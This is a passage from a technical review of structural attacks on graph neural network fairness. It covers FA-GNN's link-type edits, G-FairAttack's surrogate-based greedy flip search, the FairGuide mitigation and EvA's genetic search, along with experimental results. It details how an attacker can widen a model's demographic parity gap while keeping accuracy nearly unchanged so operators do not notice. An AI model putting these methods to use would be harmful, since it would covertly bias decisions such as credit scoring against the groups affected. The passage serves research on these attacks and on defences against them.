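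They also used three real networks: two samples of Pokec, with about 67,000 users each, and a co-author network of 20,111 computer scientists. The task on the co-author network was to predict whether a scientist worked on databases, and the sensitive attribute was gender. DD had the largest effect on all three networks. On Pokec-z, one group was already behind on the clean graph. Adding 10 percent more links of the DD type that hurt this group brought a GCN's ΔDP to about 20 points, while reaching a similar gap in the other direction took 20 percent more links. EE had a consistent effect on the Pokec samples but little on the co-author network, where DE, whose effect is unpredictable according to the derivation, clearly shifted the gap.

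DD links also widened the gap for GraphSAGE, GAT and the fairness-aware designs FairGNN and NIFTY, although the GAT results on Pokec varied a lot between runs. The attack still had much of its effect when the attacker had true labels for only 10 percent of nodes and used a surrogate GCN to guess the rest. Random links and two attacks that other researchers had designed to reduce accuracy had little effect on fairness.

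Hussain and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy from DD links. Their explanation, that DD works by adding errors, does not fully account for this. On Pokec-z, where about 64 percent of users are in the larger group, widening the gap by 10 points through added errors alone would lower accuracy by 3.6 to 6.4 points. If accuracy hardly changed while the gap widened that much, errors must have fallen among people not directly involved in the new links, whom the derivation leaves out.

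Retraining may be part of the reason. Hussain and colleagues used poisoning attacks, retraining every model on each edited graph, so the new links could change the model's parameters and therefore its predictions for people far from any edit. Their results therefore don't show how DD links affect a model that is already trained. Zhang and colleagues later tested DD links on trained models and found that they widened some gaps but narrowed a GCN's gap on Pokec.

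Theory gives some reason to expect fixed models to be vulnerable too. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) considers a simple GNN trained on data in which label and group coincide perfectly, and compares its predictions for two test nodes with the same label but different groups. The expected difference between the predictions grows as the share of same-label neighbours around these nodes moves away from its level in training. Editing links after training can shift this share, though few real datasets have labels and groups that coincide completely.

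### The links that a search chose at test time

G-FairAttack has no rule about link types, because it scores possible flips by their effect on a surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues sorted the links that it flipped in evasion attacks into the same four types:

| Graph | EE | ED | DE | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 43.5% | 28.4% | 14.4% | 14.0% |
| Pokec | 25.5% | 23.5% | 26.4% | 24.6% |
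| Credit | 74.9% | 7.4% | 16.1% | 1.7% |

DD links are the rarest type of changed link on Facebook and Credit, which suggests that they are not generally the best way to widen a gap. The large share of EE links is at most weak evidence for the other half of the FA-GNN explanation, because the figures combine added and removed links, and removing an EE link should have the opposite effect to adding one. The figures also show only which links the search chose, not how much each type contributed to the gap.

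The make-up of the graphs may explain some of the pattern. In the Pokec-z sample that Hussain and colleagues used, random pairs of users would be 27 percent EE, 23 percent ED, 27 percent DE and 23 percent DD. The links that G-FairAttack flipped on its smaller Pokec sample are within two percentage points of each of these shares, so there is little sign that the attack selects for any type. On Credit, where 78 percent of labels are positive, about 66 percent of random pairs would share a label, compared with 82 percent of the pairs whose links G-FairAttack flipped. The uneven mix of labels therefore explains only part of the pattern on Credit.

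The limit on changes in prediction loss could be another reason. If DD links add errors, as Hussain and colleagues argue, they also tend to raise the loss, and G-FairAttack penalizes flips that change it. But this would not explain why DD links are so much more common on Pokec than on Credit. The mix also depends on whether the model is retrained. In poisoning attacks on Credit, only 38.6 percent of the links were EE. Zhang and colleagues do not explain these differences.

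The one-person example shows why link types are an unreliable guide. The new neighbour lowered the customer's score because its value was 0.1, which the model computes from attributes and links, not from the true label. If both people repay and belong to the same group, the new link is of type EE, and by the FA-GNN reasoning it should reduce errors. But if the model wrongly gave the neighbour that low value, the link in this example turns a correct prediction into a false negative. Labels only approximate the model's values, and they don't show how many links a person has or how close their score is to the threshold.

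### Adding links to narrow the gap

The same mechanism can reduce bias. In *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*, Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021) added links between users from different regions to the input of a trained GCN on Pokec. ΔEO was 10.3 points with 50 added links, 9.3 points with 1,000 and 5.2 points with 5,000. Accuracy fell noticeably over the same range, from 71.3 to 67.6 percent, but the method did not try to limit this loss. Adding 5,000 links is a small change to a graph of 67,796 users, and the experiment is direct evidence that new links can change a fairness gap after training.

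Lu and colleagues designed a more selective method, FairGuide, which adds links before a GNN is trained and doesn't need its predictions. It first clusters people by their attributes, then spreads the cluster memberships along the links to divide people roughly into communities. Next, it estimates how adding each missing link would change the parity gap in community membership, and gives extra weight to links between groups. It adds the most promising links, with some randomness, and repeats the process on the updated graph.

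The table shows the ΔDP of GCNs trained on the original graphs and on graphs with links added by each method. Every method added the same number of links, equal to 4 percent of existing links on GitHub, 3 percent on Pokec-n and 1.5 percent on Pokec-z.

| Graph | Original | Random links | Links from a link predictor | FairGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 12.5 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Pokec-n | 8.5 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
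| Pokec-z | 9.1 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

FairGuide lowered AUC by 1.1 points on GitHub and Pokec-z and by 0.5 on Pokec-n. These results show that the choice of links matters much more than the number, although, like those for FA-GNN, they do not cover fixed models. An attacker could use the same estimates to pick the links that widen the gap in community membership.

FairGuide narrows gaps between groups and FA-GNN's DD attack widens them, though both rely on links between groups. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022) gives a reason to expect narrowing. As more of a person's neighbours come from the other group, averaging makes the two groups' vectors more alike, which lowers an upper bound on the difference between them. That argument covers links between groups in general, whereas DD links specifically pair the truly positive members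 of one group with the truly negative members of the other. This pulls the first group's scores down and the second's up, which narrows the gap if the first group's scores were higher and widens it if they were lower. Hussain and colleagues warn that well-meant efforts to connect different groups could therefore make an existing disadvantage worse.

Links added to reduce bias can increase it further away in the graph. *k-hop Fairness* (2026) studies bias in network structure at different distances, for predicting new links. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, adding links to reduce bias between nodes two steps apart also reduced it between direct neighbours, but increased it between nodes three steps apart.

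## How an attack is searched for under a limit on accuracy change

Link types don't reliably predict the effect of a single edit, so an attacker with a limited number of edits has to estimate the effect of each candidate edit separately. G-FairAttack does this on a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains to stand in for the victim. In the evasion form of the attack, the attacker trains the surrogate once on the clean graph, tests edge flips on it, and keeps those that widen its parity gap without changing its prediction loss much.

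### The optimization problem

Zhang and colleagues set the attacker the following task, where $g_\theta$ is the surrogate, $A$ the clean adjacency matrix and $A'$ the edited one:

$$\max_{A'} \ \Delta\text{DP}_{\text{test}}\big(g_{\theta^*}(A', X)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \text{flips}(A, A') \le B, \qquad \big|\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(g_{\theta^*}(A, X)) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(g_{\theta^*}(A', X))\big| \le \epsilon$$

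The parameters $\theta^*$ come from training the surrogate on $A$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the surrogate's average cross-entropy loss over the labelled training nodes. The budget $B$ is 5 percent of the number of links on the Facebook and Pokec graphs and 1 percent on Credit. The limit $\epsilon$ is 5 percent of the loss on the clean graph.

The attacker measures the gap on test nodes but the loss on training nodes, because the loss requires true labels. Training nodes make up 50 percent of the nodes on Facebook, 13 percent on Pokec and 20 percent on Credit. The problem does not include the victim's accuracy on test nodes, which an operator would probably monitor. The limit keeps that accuracy steady only if the surrogate responds to edits much as the victim does, training nodes respond much as test nodes do, and loss tracks accuracy.

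Loss does not always track accuracy closely. Suppose the clean loss is 0.5, so the limit allows a rise of 0.025. If a truly positive person's score falls from 0.52 to 0.48, a correct prediction becomes wrong, but that person's loss rises by only $\ln(0.52/0.48)$, or 0.08. If enough people had scores this close to the threshold, 31 percent of the training predictions could go from right to wrong within the limit. The limit also applies to decreases in loss, so raising the scores of many truly positive people from 0.7 to 0.9 could break it without changing any predictions. Only experiments on victim models can show whether test accuracy stays nearly the same.

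### A surrogate for victims of several kinds

The surrogate is the simplified two-layer GCN from the previous section, with plain averaging and no nonlinear step. Its scores are

$$g_\theta(A, X) = Z\theta, \qquad Z = \hat D^{-1}\hat A\,\hat D^{-1}\hat A\,X$$

where $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with self-links and $\hat D$ holds the row sums of $\hat A$. There is one parameter per attribute, or 13 on Credit. The surrogate predicts the positive class when the raw score $Z_i\theta$ is at least 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5 after conversion to the range from 0 to 1.

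The attacker does not know whether the victim is fairness-aware, or in what way. Zhang and colleagues sort the fairness terms that such models minimize into three kinds. Some models penalize ΔDP itself. Others, including FairGNN, reduce the mutual information between scores and groups, which measures how much a person's score reveals about their group. EDITS and similar methods reduce the Wasserstein distance between groups. To represent all three, the surrogate trains on cross-entropy plus $\alpha$ times the total variation between the groups' score distributions:

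$$\text{TV} = \int_0^1 |f_0(z) - f_1(z)|\,dz$$

Here $f_s(z)$ is the density of scores in group $s$, meaning how concentrated they are near $z$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 1. A finite list of scores has no smooth density, so the method replaces each score with a narrow bump, adds up the bumps in each group, and compares the two groups' curves at 1,000 or 10,000 points.

The reason for this choice is a theorem in the paper, which shows that total variation (TV) is an upper bound on the other measures, so training that makes it small makes them small too. ΔDP, the difference in positive rates, is the integral of $f_0 - f_1$ from 0.5 to 1, which cannot exceed the integral of $|f_0 - f_1|$ over the whole range. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative score curves. Those curves are never further apart than TV, and the range of scores has length 1, so the area is also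 at most TV.

Mutual information $I$ needs extra conditions. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the groups' shares of the population and $f$ is the density of everyone's scores, the proof first shows that

$$I \le \int_0^1 \frac{P_0P_1\,(f_0(z)-f_1(z))^2}{f(z)}\,dz$$

The theorem assumes that $f(z)$ is at least $P_0P_1$ at every score, so the factor $P_0P_1/f(z)$ is at most 1 and can be dropped. The proof also assumes that $f_0$ and $f_1$ never differ by more than 1, so squaring the difference does not increase it, and what remains is at most TV. The second assumption seems to hold on these graphs, where the largest differences that Zhang and colleagues found averaged 0.14 on Facebook, 0.10 on Pokec and 0.04 on Credit. The first is harder to satisfy, because with two groups of equal size the density must be at least 0.25 everywhere between 0 and 1. A model that gives nearly everyone a similar score would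 not meet this condition.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always ensure the first condition, and they prove a second version under a weaker one, that the integral of $(P_0P_1/f)^2$ is at most 1. They measured averages of 0.86, 0.46 and 0.59 for this integral on the three graphs. The second version gives a looser bound, $I \le \sqrt{\text{TV}}$, so a total variation of 0.04 guarantees only that mutual information is at most 0.2.

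Even where the bounds hold, they only describe how fair the surrogate is on the clean graph. The surrogate may still react differently to an edge flip than the victim would, because two models with equally small gaps can have different parameters. Direct evidence is mixed. In evasion attacks on the Facebook dataset, Zhang and colleagues compared the full surrogate with one with a ΔDP penalty and one without a fairness term. Against FairGNN, which had a ΔDP of 6.2 points on the clean graph, attacks using the full surrogate raised the gap to 8.6 points, while attacks using either alternative raised it only to 6.35. Against EDITS, the gap reached 4.2 points with both the full surrogate and the one without a fairness term.

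### Why the largest gradient can mislead

A graph like Credit has too many possible sets of 2,000 flips to check them all. G-FairAttack therefore works greedily, making the best single flip and then searching for the next one on the edited graph.

Many earlier attacks on accuracy also flip one edge at a time but use gradients to choose it. One of the first was GradArgmax, from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018). It attaches a coefficient to every pair of nodes, linked or not, and calculates how fast the attacker's objective would change if that coefficient moved slightly. It then selects the pair with the largest gradient and adds or deletes the edge between them, depending on the gradient's sign. The main advantage of this approach is that a single calculation covers all pairs.

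A gradient can favor the wrong flip because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while a flip changes an entry of the matrix from 0 to 1 or back. Suppose an attacker wants to maximize $f(x, y) = x - x^2 + y^2/2$, where $x$ and $y$ are 1 if the corresponding link is present and 0 if it is absent. If neither link is present at the start, the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient method adds the first link. This leaves the objective at 0, whereas adding the second link would have raised it to 0.5. With continuous variables, the attacker could avoid the problem by taking a smaller step, but a link cannot be partly present.

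A further difficulty for fairness attacks is that a gradient method has to use scores in place of yes-or-no predictions, as the ΔDP penalty does in training. G-FairAttack instead recomputes the surrogate's predictions after each candidate flip and counts them.

Gradients also take a lot of memory. A full matrix for the Credit graph has 900 million entries, and the gradient attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison ran out of memory on that graph. Direct search needs to store only the existing links and the attributes.

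In the Facebook data, Zhang and colleagues recorded the surrogate's gap after each flip, with a budget of 0.5 percent of the links. The gap rose quickly and then levelled off under direct search, but the gradient method did not reliably raise it. They also compared single steps of direct search with single steps of Metattack, a gradient method for poisoning attacks, from the same starting graphs. Direct search raised the gap in 28 steps and lowered it in one, while Metattack raised it in five and lowered it in five.

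*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) still uses gradients, but tries to reduce their errors, which it attributes to the same jump in an edge's value between 0 and 1 and to instability in the surrogate. It samples the gradient at several points along the jump instead of only at the start. To limit computation, it does this only for a shortlist of candidate edges.

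### Scoring a flip by its effects on bias and loss

For each candidate flip $i$, let $q_i$ be the change it makes in the surrogate's parity gap and $p_i$ the change it makes in the surrogate's training loss. With no limit on the loss, the attacker would pick the flip with the largest $q_i$. To account for the loss, Zhang and colleagues first solve an easier problem in which links can change by fractions. In that problem, the gap widens fastest along its gradient. If the loss must not change, the best direction is that gradient minus its component along the gradient of the loss. They then replace the two gradients with the measured effects $q$ and $p$.

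The score is therefore $r = q - cp$, with $c$ chosen so that $r$ has no component along $p$. Setting $p \cdot r = 0$ gives $p \cdot q - c\|p\|^2 = 0$, and so

$$r = q - \frac{p \cdot q}{\|p\|^2}\,p$$

The coefficient $c$ is also the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin that predicts $q$ from $p$. It gives the typical gain in bias per unit of loss among the current candidates, and a flip scores well if it adds more bias than its effect on the loss would predict. With three candidates, $p = (2, 1, 0)$ and $q = (3, 1, 1)$, the coefficient is 7/5, or 1.4:

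| Flip | Change in loss, $p$ | Change in bias, $q$ | Predicted change in bias, $1.4p$ | Score, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first flip adds the most bias, but the third wins because it adds some bias at no cost in loss.

This is the rule in the paper's pseudocode. The formula in the main text defines both vectors as effects on the loss. This is evidently a typo, because the coefficient would then always be 1. The formula also multiplies the coefficient by $|p_i|$ instead of $p_i$, so when $c$ is positive, a flip that lowers the loss gets a bonus under the pseudocode but a penalty under the main text.

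A flip chosen by its score can still change the loss. The condition $p \cdot r = 0$ means that, to a first approximation, the loss would not change if the attacker adjusted all the candidate links at once in proportion to their scores. The example meets this condition, since 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 1 = 0. But the attacker makes one whole flip, which changes the loss by that flip's $p_i$. Without the third candidate, the other two would keep the same scores, so the attacker would choose the first and the loss would rise by 2.

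The search can also choose a flip that narrows the gap. Zhang and colleagues say their search provably increases the attacker's objective, but this is guaranteed only if it picks the largest $q_i$ and that value is positive. For example, suppose two candidates have $p = (-3, 1)$ and $q = (-1, 0.2)$. The coefficient is 0.32 and the scores are −0.04 and −0.12, so the search picks the first flip even though it narrows the gap. The pseudocode has no rule for stopping when no flip helps.

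A check at the start of each round enforces the limit. The search continues while it is within the flip budget and the total change in loss is at most $\epsilon$. Because the check comes before each flip, the final flip can push this change past the limit, and the procedure keeps that flip. The limit may seldom matter in practice. In tests on Facebook against a GCN and a model with a ΔDP penalty, the change in training loss stayed below 0.5 percent, a tenth of the limit. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the adjustment for loss and the limit, the loss changed much more as the budget grew.

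### The cost of trying flips

Running the surrogate on the whole graph for every pair of nodes would take on the order of $n^4$ operations per flip, where $n$ is the number of nodes, or about $8 \times 10^{17}$ for Credit. G-FairAttack reduces this computation by updating only the scores that a flip can change and trying only a shortlist of flips.

The update relies on the surrogate being linear. Let $m_u$ be the average attributes of person $u$ and their neighbours, and $\hat d_u$ the number of people in that average. $Z_i$ is then the average of $m$ over person $i$ and their neighbours. A new link between $u$ and $v$ changes $m_u$ to

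$$m_u' = \frac{\hat d_u m_u + x_v}{\hat d_u + 1}$$

where $x_v$ holds $v$'s own attributes, and it changes $m_v$ in the same way. The rest of the calculation depends on where a person stands in relation to the link:

- For the endpoint $u$, the new value is $Z_u' = (\hat d_u Z_u - m_u + m_u' + m_v')/(\hat d_u + 1)$, and similarly for $v$.
- For a neighbour $i$ of $u$, the value changes by $(m_u' - m_u)/\hat d_i$. A neighbour of both endpoints gets one such change from each.
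- For everyone else, nothing changes.

Removing a link works the same way in reverse.

To build the shortlist, the method ranks pairs by an importance score that adds up $M - |Z_i\theta|$ over the endpoints and all their neighbours, where $M$ is the largest $|Z_i\theta|$ in the graph. People near the threshold add the most to it. Because no term is negative, however, pairs with many neighbours tend to rank highly even if few of those neighbours are close to the threshold. On Credit the search keeps the top 0.01 percent, or about 45,000 pairs. (The pseudocode writes the starting set with the symbol for existing links, but the formulas for adding links and the stated cost imply that it covers all pairs.)

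With average degree $\bar d$, $d_x$ attributes and $a$ shortlisted flips, each round takes on the order of $\bar d n^2 + d_x a n$ operations. The first term comes from ranking all the pairs, and the second from trying the shortlisted flips. For Credit, the terms are about 12 billion and 18 billion, and an attack needs about 2,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they shortlisted 0.05 percent of candidates instead of 1 percent, in 95 percent less time. For very large graphs, they suggest splitting the ranking across processors or replacing it with a random sample, at the risk of missing good flips.

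### What the attacker has to know and control

In the gray-box setting, the attacker knows all the links, labels and sensitive attributes, and the search can pick any pair of nodes in the graph. Zhang and colleagues justify this level of knowledge mainly by citing eight earlier attacks on accuracy with broadly the same assumptions. They argue that the weak access control that would let an attacker edit links is a particular risk in edge computing, where data is stored on many small servers near its users.

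These assumptions are common in earlier research, but real attackers may not meet them. The search can also require more access than Zhang and colleagues describe. Someone who has hijacked a few hundred inactive accounts can change only those accounts' links, but the search might pick a link between two other accounts. It would be easy to restrict the candidates to pairs that include a hijacked account, but the main experiments don't do this. In *Are Your Models Still Fair?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) object that editing links between existing nodes may be impossible in practice, so they add new nodes instead.

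Zhang and colleagues also say they follow earlier work in taking two further precautions against detection: no node may lose all its links, and the distribution of link counts should look the same after the attack. However, their pseudocode enforces only the flip budget and the limit on the loss.

Some simpler attacks did better against a plain GCN, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate's fairness term, which a plain GCN does not have. They suggest giving that term a smaller weight $\alpha$ for such victims. But an attacker who cannot see the victim model would not know when to do this, so Zhang and colleagues kept $\alpha$ the same in all their experiments.

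G-FairAttack gives an operator an example of the damage a well-informed attacker could do, but not an upper limit, because a better search could find more damaging edits within the same budget.

### Searching for whole sets of flips

A greedy search can miss flips that work only in combination. Suppose a person's score is the average of four values and equals 0.6. A new neighbour with a value of 0.2 lowers it to 0.52, and a second one lowers it to 0.467. Neither link changes the prediction alone, so each has $q_i = 0$ for this person, and the search favours adding the first only if it also affects someone else. G-FairAttack also never reverses a flip, so an early choice that turns out badly permanently uses up part of the budget.

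*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches over complete sets of edge flips with a genetic algorithm, which uses only the value of the accuracy and so works even though accuracy has no useful gradient. Each candidate is a list of flips as long as the budget allows. The search starts with a population of random lists, usually 1,024, and measures the model's accuracy on the graph that each one produces. It keeps the most damaging lists, splices pairs of them together to make new ones, and changes a few entries at random, repeating this process 500 times. New flips must touch at least one node under attack, and the search stops targeting nodes that the model already misclassifies.

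EvA was considerably stronger than gradient attacks. On CoraML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, a GCN had 81 percent accuracy on the clean graph. With a budget of 5 percent, PRBCD, a leading gradient attack, lowered this to 66 percent, and EvA lowered it to 53 percent. Across their experiments, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA caused an additional drop of about 11 percent on average compared with the best previous attack.

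Much of the improvement came from using the true objective. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* included a simple genetic search that used a smooth loss instead of accuracy and was not competitive with gradient attacks. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues rebuilt it, accuracy on CoraML was 79 percent at a 5 percent budget. Replacing the loss with accuracy lowered this to 54 percent, while better random changes alone lowered it only to 73 percent. Their explanation is that cross-entropy rewards an attacker for making wrong predictions even more wrong, which wastes flips.

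Combinations of flips seem to matter as well. Against a single node, PRBCD did better with a budget of one flip and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes of CoraML and EvA on two. For these attacks, Akhondzadeh and colleagues had to go back to a smooth loss, because the accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1 and can't be used to tell which failed attempts came close. An attack on ΔDP could have the same problem if the group is small or few people are near the threshold.

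EvA did not test fairness. Its attacks on citation and product networks targeted accuracy, the share of nodes with a robustness certificate, and two properties of conformal prediction, a method that outputs sets of possible labels. A robustness certificate is a proof that a node's prediction would survive a limited number of edits. The attack on certificates is the closest parallel to a fairness attack because it reduced the share of nodes with a certificate while the model's accuracy stayed the same, so a check on labelled data would not have revealed it. Targeting ΔDP with a penalty for lost accuracy would only require changing the formula that ranks the lists, but how well this would work is an open question.

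With a population of 1,024 over 500 rounds, EvA evaluates the model about 512,000 times, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues concede may be unrealistic in some settings. An attacker could evaluate a surrogate model instead, as G-FairAttack does, but the edits would then also have to work on the victim model. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested an attacker with limited access to a large citation network. The attacker controlled 1,000 randomly chosen nodes and targeted a different set of 1,500. With a budget of 5 percent, EvA lowered accuracy to 53.9 percent and PRBCD lowered it to 54.7 percent, so an attacker who controls only a small part of a graph can seriously reduce accuracy.

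## Experiments on trained graph convolution and GraphSAGE models

Zhang and colleagues tested G-FairAttack as an evasion attack by comparing each trained victim model's predictions before and after the edits. With GCN victims, the parity gap usually widened while accuracy and AUC changed by less than a point. But some GCN victims hardly changed, and on GraphSAGE the attack did little better than random edits.

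### The graphs, the victims and the other attacks

The main experiments used three graphs:

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Prediction | Groups | Test nodes | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,045 | 53,498 | education type | gender | about 314 | 5%, or 2,675 flips |
| Pokec | 7,659 | 41,100 | working field | region | about 1,915 | 5%, or 2,055 flips |
| Credit | 30,000 | 200,526 | default on a payment | age | about 9,000 | 1%, or 2,005 flips |

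The Facebook accounts appear to be one user's friends, taken from anonymized data that Stanford SNAP published. Credit is the only dataset where one prediction is clearly better for the person than the other. On Facebook and Pokec, a wider gap means that the rates at which the model assigns an education type or a working field differ more between the two groups, which may or may not harm anyone.

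On each graph, Zhang and colleagues attacked a plain GCN, a GCN trained with a ΔDP penalty, FairGNN, and a GCN run on a graph processed by EDITS. They used three random seeds and reported the average and standard deviation.

Three other attacks had the same budgets. One flips links between random pairs of nodes. FA-GNN, from Hussain and colleagues, adds random DD links, which join people who differ in both label and group. Gradient ascent repeatedly flips the link with the largest gradient of ΔDP, using a GCN surrogate without a fairness term.

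### How small the budgets are

The budgets are small relative to the number of links, but not always relative to the number of people. Each flip changes two people's links, so 2,675 flips on Facebook make 5,350 changes to friend lists, or about five per account. The average is about one change for every two users on Pokec and one for every seven or eight customers on Credit. An attacker on Facebook would therefore have to alter the friend lists of a large part of the network or alter a few lists very heavily, and either could attract attention even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

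The Facebook budget may also be more than 5 percent of the graph. *PyGDebias*, by Dong, Lei and colleagues, describes the software library that supplied the data and also lists 53,498 links. An online catalogue entry for what seems to be the same friend circle, *G-35MVR facebook_107*, has the same number, with a note that some pairs have multiple links. If the file lists every friendship twice, there are only 26,749 friendships, or about 51 per account instead of 102. A 5 percent budget would then be 1,337 flips. If the attack instead took 5 percent of the doubled count, its 2,675 flips would equal 10 percent of all friendships.

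### Results on GCN victims

The table shows each victim before and after G-FairAttack, in percent for accuracy and AUC and in percentage points for the gaps.

| Graph | Victim | Accuracy | AUC | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | GCN | 80.89 → 81.00 | 64.53 → 64.20 | 5.30 → 8.13 | 0.52 → 2.38 |
| Facebook | ΔDP penalty | 80.36 → 81.00 | 64.09 → 63.30 | 3.06 → 6.84 | 0.38 → 1.74 |
| Facebook | FairGNN | 79.94 → 79.46 | 65.24 → 64.34 | 2.00 → 3.23 | 0.97 → 1.79 |
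| Facebook | EDITS | 79.30 → 78.24 | 70.95 → 68.12 | 0.27 → 5.55 | 0.38 → 1.23 |
| Pokec | GCN | 67.09 → 67.24 | 72.87 → 72.91 | 7.13 → 5.08 | 8.75 → 6.69 |
| Pokec | ΔDP penalty | 66.75 → 65.97 | 71.08 → 71.11 | 2.41 → 6.03 | 1.73 → 7.14 |
| Pokec | FairGNN | 65.42 → 65.33 | 69.71 → 69.83 | 1.37 → 2.63 | 0.81 → 2.30 |
| Pokec | EDITS | 64.68 → 64.91 | 70.89 → 70.99 | 1.89 → 4.25 | 5.15 → 6.18 |
| Credit | GCN | 70.75 → 71.00 | 70.48 → 70.44 | 13.30 → 13.64 | 12.29 → 12.75 |
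| Credit | ΔDP penalty | 71.60 → 71.32 | 70.26 → 70.21 | 0.63 → 3.01 | 0.66 → 2.08 |
| Credit | FairGNN | 71.98 → 72.01 | 67.32 → 67.30 | 2.65 → 2.79 | 0.94 → 1.12 |
| Credit | EDITS | 70.99 → 69.88 | 69.11 → 69.04 | 7.49 → 7.56 | 6.15 → 6.93 |

ΔDP rose in 11 of the 12 cases, and by more than one point in eight. ΔEO rose in the same 11 cases, although the search is designed to increase only ΔDP. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 points. AUC fell by 2.8 points for EDITS on Facebook and by less than one point in the other cases.

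The attack was most consistent against the model with a ΔDP penalty, whose gap grew by 3.8 points on Facebook, 3.6 on Pokec and 2.4 on Credit. The Pokec result is the clearest because the test set is fairly large and the standard deviations are small (0.3 points for ΔDP before the attack and 0.5 after it). Accuracy on Pokec fell by 0.78 points, or about 15 people out of 1,915. If the two regions had equally many test users, widening the gap by 3.6 points would take at least 35 changed predictions. With exactly 35 changes, about 25 would have gone from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The corrections would have offset only some of the new errors, but an operator would still have seen accuracy fall by less than a point, with no loss of AUC.

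### Where the attack failed

The attack made the plain GCN on Pokec fairer, lowering ΔDP from 7.1 to 5.1 points. Its surrogate has a fairness term that a plain GCN lacks, but this difference can't fully explain the drop, because gradient ascent used a surrogate without the term and lowered ΔDP further, to 3.6 points. FA-GNN lowered it to 1.6 points.

Part of the reason might be that the clean models favoured different regions, so their gaps ran in opposite directions. This would fit FA-GNN's results on Pokec, where the same kind of edits shrank the GCN's gap but raised the ΔDP-penalty model's gap from 2.4 to 5.8 points. Without the signed gaps, this remains a guess.

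On Credit, the gap grew by only 0.34 points for the plain GCN, 0.14 for FairGNN and 0.07 for EDITS. The standard deviations, between 1.0 and 2.3 points, describe how much the gap differs between trained models. Because the same model scores both graphs in an evasion test, it would be more useful to know how much the *change* in the gap varies between seeds, but the published averages and deviations don't show this. A change of 0.14 points could be consistent across the three runs or an average of rises and falls, and either way it is too small to matter much.

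With EDITS, random flips and G-FairAttack produced exactly the same accuracy, AUC, ΔDP and ΔEO on Credit, with the same standard deviations. On Pokec, the three other attacks left all four numbers unchanged from the clean graph. EDITS changes the links again before the GCN uses them, so it probably turned different attacked graphs into the same processed graph. On Facebook, random flips raised the gap with EDITS from 0.3 to 4.7 points and G-FairAttack raised it to 5.6, so most of that increase did not depend on choosing the links carefully.

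For the other GCN victims, the choice of links mattered. Random flips never raised ΔDP by more than about 0.2 points, and on Facebook they reduced the ΔDP-penalty model's gap from 3.1 points to 0.2. FA-GNN, by contrast, produced larger gaps than G-FairAttack for the plain GCN on Facebook (8.7 points) and Credit (15.0 points), and for FairGNN on Pokec (3.3 points).

### Whether the limit on loss made a difference

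When Zhang and colleagues removed both the limit on the loss and the adjustment for loss in each flip's score, the attack still widened the gap on Facebook, but it changed the training loss much more than the full attack did. The full attack had stayed far below the limit, so the adjusted score is the more likely cause, but removing both parts at once leaves this uncertain. The comparison also covers only training loss, so it doesn't show whether the reduced attack would have visibly lowered accuracy or AUC on test nodes.

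Accuracy might have stayed steady even without a limit on loss, since FA-GNN has no such limit and never lowered a GCN victim's accuracy by more than 0.93 points. However, on Facebook it lowered AUC by 1.5 points for the plain GCN, 1.8 for the ΔDP-penalty model and 5.5 for FairGNN, whereas G-FairAttack lowered it by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. An operator who tracked AUC would therefore have had a better chance of noticing FA-GNN.

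### What accuracy on the Facebook graph can show

The Facebook test set has about 314 accounts, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.32 points. The ΔDP-penalty model's accuracy rises from 80.36 to 81.00 percent, which is an average of two more correct predictions per run.

A model that puts every account in the same class is a useful baseline for accuracy, and it would have no gap in either fairness measure. In two of the poisoning experiments on Facebook, all three runs had no gap in either measure and an accuracy of 78.66 percent. It is therefore reasonable to infer, though Zhang and colleagues do not state it, that putting every account in the same class gets 247 of the 314 accounts right.

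The plain GCN classified 254 accounts correctly on the clean graph, only seven more (2.2 percentage points) than if it had predicted the majority class every time. Stable accuracy on this graph therefore shows that the attack did not add many errors overall, but it is little evidence that the predictions remained useful. AUC was only about 64 to 65 percent for the first three victims, where 50 percent is chance.

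The fairness results also require only a few people to change class. In another poisoning experiment, a FairGNN had zero ΔEO in every run and an average ΔDP of 0.33 points, and it averaged one-third of a correct prediction more than the constant baseline. The simplest explanation is that the model put everyone in the same class in two runs and correctly put one person in the other class in the third. That one person would have moved ΔDP by a full point in that run, which implies about 100 test accounts in that person's group and 214 in the other. If so, the rise in the ΔDP-penalty model's ΔDP from 3.06 to 6.84 points could come from about four changed predictions in the smaller group or eight in the larger one. Even if all four were new errors, accuracy would fall by only 1.3 points.

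Credit has far more test nodes, but accuracy has a similar weakness there. About 78 percent of the labels are positive, so always predicting the positive label would probably be more accurate than any of the four victim models, which scored between 70.8 and 72.0 percent before the attack. The models did rank customers better than chance, with AUCs of 67 to 70 percent.

### GraphSAGE on the same accounts

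GraphSAGE reached 93.2 percent accuracy and an AUC of 93.8 percent on Facebook, and made about 46 more correct predictions than the constant baseline. Accuracy and AUC would both fall noticeably if the model lost useful information about the accounts. The table lists ΔDP after each attack when GraphSAGE replaces GCN in all four victim models.

| Victim | Clean | Random flips | FA-GNN | Gradient ascent | G-FairAttack |
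|---|---|---|---|---|---|
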